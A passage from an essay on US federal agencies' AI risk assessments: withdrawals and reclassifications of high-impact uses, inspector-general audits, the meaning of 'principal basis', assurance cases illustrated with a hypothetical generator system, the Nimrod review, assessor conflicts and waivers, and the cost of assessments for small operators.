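Some agencies withdrew systems. According to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, the Department of Veterans Affairs reported on the required practices for 90 deployed high-impact uses and retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Labor Department said it had paused or ended every use that did not meet the requirements. NASA said it had also removed such uses, although its inventory showed that the independent review of its one high-impact system was incomplete.

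Other agencies instead reclassified uses as not high-impact, which exempted those uses from the requirements. The Energy Department did this for two uses and the Environmental Protection Agency for one. Several large departments, including Transportation, Justice and Homeland Security, had not published an update when FedScoop checked.

Homeland Security published its AI inventory in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* reports that the department downgraded a travellers' identity tool without explanation and deleted the safeguards it had previously listed. The department also moved a licence-plate reader, in operation since September 2025, back to "pilot", a status that can exempt a system from the rules. But it raised one airport-screening tool to high-impact and described that tool's safeguards.

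The department had also retired four uses since January, three of them high-impact. One was a tool that scored how likely immigrants were to abscond. A researcher at the Brookings Institution guessed that the tool had not worked as intended. If so, the department might have dropped it without any assessment. No agency gave vulnerability to attack as the reason for any of the withdrawals that FedScoop described.

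This evidence could understate the effect of assessments, since a system that an agency rejects at the planning stage may never appear in an inventory. It could also overstate the effect, because agencies retire software for many reasons and might have retired some of these tools anyway. To show how much an assessment mattered, an agency would have to publish the findings and what it changed as a result.

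Audits of individual agencies found that many assessments did not exist. ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026) reports that the tax inspector general examined five high-impact systems that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses to select work. Two had no documented impact assessment, and four had no records of data quality tests. IRS staff said that they had checked the data, but auditors could not verify this without records.

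At the Agriculture Department, 73 of 82 AI uses lacked the security authorisation that the department requires for every computer system, according to MeriTalk's *USDA AI Systems Lack Key Cybersecurity Controls, OIG Finds*. The department's inspector general concluded that the department had put adopting AI ahead of securing it. The auditors could not confirm the total of 82 because the department relied on its offices to report their own systems.

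### Which systems count as high-impact

Whether an AI use is assessed depends largely on whether the department labels it high-impact. In the 2025 inventories, Veterans Affairs gave 59% of its AI uses that label and Homeland Security 23%. The Department of Health and Human Services gave it to two of nearly 450, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* That number is surprisingly low because health is one of the areas in OMB's definition of high-impact AI, though the departments do different work and the health department may use AI mostly for paperwork.

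Most disputes are about whether the AI's output is a "principal basis" for a decision. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, interpreted that phrase in a memo. According to MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring*, the memo treats AI as high-impact when officials merely approve its conclusion, but generally not when they study the applicant's records themselves.

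This distinction is sensible, and it would work for the generator too, where the engineer can either check the machine's own gauges or simply click "approve". But her habits can change while the software and its label stay the same, and a cut in staff may be enough to change them. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, reports that an Agriculture Department IT official no longer considers human review workable with the staff available. A system that passed because people would check its output needs a new assessment when those people leave.

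### Assurance cases

Engineers in other dangerous industries use safety cases to help with unanswered questions. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988, which killed 167 people. A security assurance case uses the same format to argue that a system is acceptably secure against attacks.

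The writer starts with one main claim, divides it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. For the limited version of the generator system, the main claim could be that no attack on the AI can cost more than $2 million. The case might look like this, with invented evidence:

| Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The AI cannot send commands to the generator | Engineers traced the wiring and found a link that carries data only outwards | A contractor could add a connection later |
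| The engineer would reject dangerous advice | She rejected all ten false recommendations in a drill | She knew it was a drill |
| Bad advice that she accepts costs at most $2m | Repair bills from past maintenance mistakes | An attacker could choose a worse mistake |

The entries in this table do not depend on how often anyone attacks. The operator needs a probability only to claim that the limited version is a better purchase than the alarm system, which is true if p is below 2.5%. Its 300 failed test attacks do not establish that p is this low, so the operator can write that the financial claim is unproven while the security claim has reasonable support.

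The first claim also covers unlisted attacks because it does not depend on how the AI responds to them. An assurance case for the full version could not include this claim and would have to rely on the protective device instead.

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, in *Eliminative Argumentation* (2015), suggest building the case around doubts. The writer lists every reason a claim might be false, then uses evidence to remove them one at a time. The result is a count, such as three doubts removed out of five. The remaining two show what to investigate next, but three out of five does not mean the claim is 60% likely to be true. A writer could raise the count by adding trivial doubts and removing them, and the count cannot include doubts nobody has thought of.

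Listing unknowns in an assessment is useless if nobody has to act on them. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case was only about a year old. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the contractor had left about 40% of hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified", and that the officials responsible had not read the reports carefully enough to notice. Many of them assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades.

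An operator can guard against this by deciding, before the assessment begins, that the AI will get no permission that depends on an unsupported claim. For example, if nobody can show that the engineer would catch a dangerous restart, the AI may not propose restarts. Comiter's test lacks this rule, but even with it, somebody still has to judge how much evidence is enough.

### Assessors who want the system

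The people who write an assessment often want the system to pass. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence of safety and overlook evidence against it. She would rather they look for ways it could fail. A red team does this for attacks, if its pay does not depend on the project going ahead.

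In the United States, OMB gives each agency's chief AI officer conflicting jobs, because the officer must promote the agency's AI goals but can also waive safeguards. A Homeland Security directive that took effect in September 2026 goes further, letting the department's chief AI officer waive any of the department's own AI rules, including outright prohibitions. Critics quoted in FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026) objected that the waivers need no independent review and have no expiry date. A waiver must still be consistent with law and government-wide policy, but one critic expected a capable officer to find a justification for almost anything.

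Formal waivers seem to have been rare before then. In April, FedScoop found one in use at the Energy Department's Los Alamos laboratory, where the chief AI officer had waived independent review for a document-search tool that was not classed as high-impact. Agencies must justify and report waivers, and they have little need for them if they can reclassify a system instead.

Outside reviewers could correct for some of this, but secrecy often keeps them out. GAO counted 126 active AI uses at the IRS in June 2025 and found that 65 did not have to be disclosed publicly because they were either too sensitive or research projects. Some of this secrecy is justified. Comiter points out that the data and models an outsider needs to check a system for fairness are also what an attacker needs to practise on. He suggests letting a trusted third party audit the system privately. For the generator, an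 inspector could examine the wiring and the red team's results, and the operator could publish only the conclusion and the unresolved doubts.

### The cost for small operators

Comiter expects companies to complain about the burden, and wants the test to be compulsory only for government and high-risk private uses. But a small water company can run a high-risk system with very few staff. Suppose a thorough assessment of the generator system, including a red team, costs $100,000. The limited version earns at most $48,000 a year more than the alarm system, so even if attacks were rare, the extra earnings would take more than two years to cover the assessment. A small operator could sensibly buy the alarm system without any assessment.

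If 20 utilities want the same product, they can split the cost of one test of the model and pay $5,000 each. Each plant still needs its own assessment of what the AI connects to, which permissions it has and who would take over if it failed. This is the cheapest part, because the plant's own engineers can do most of it.
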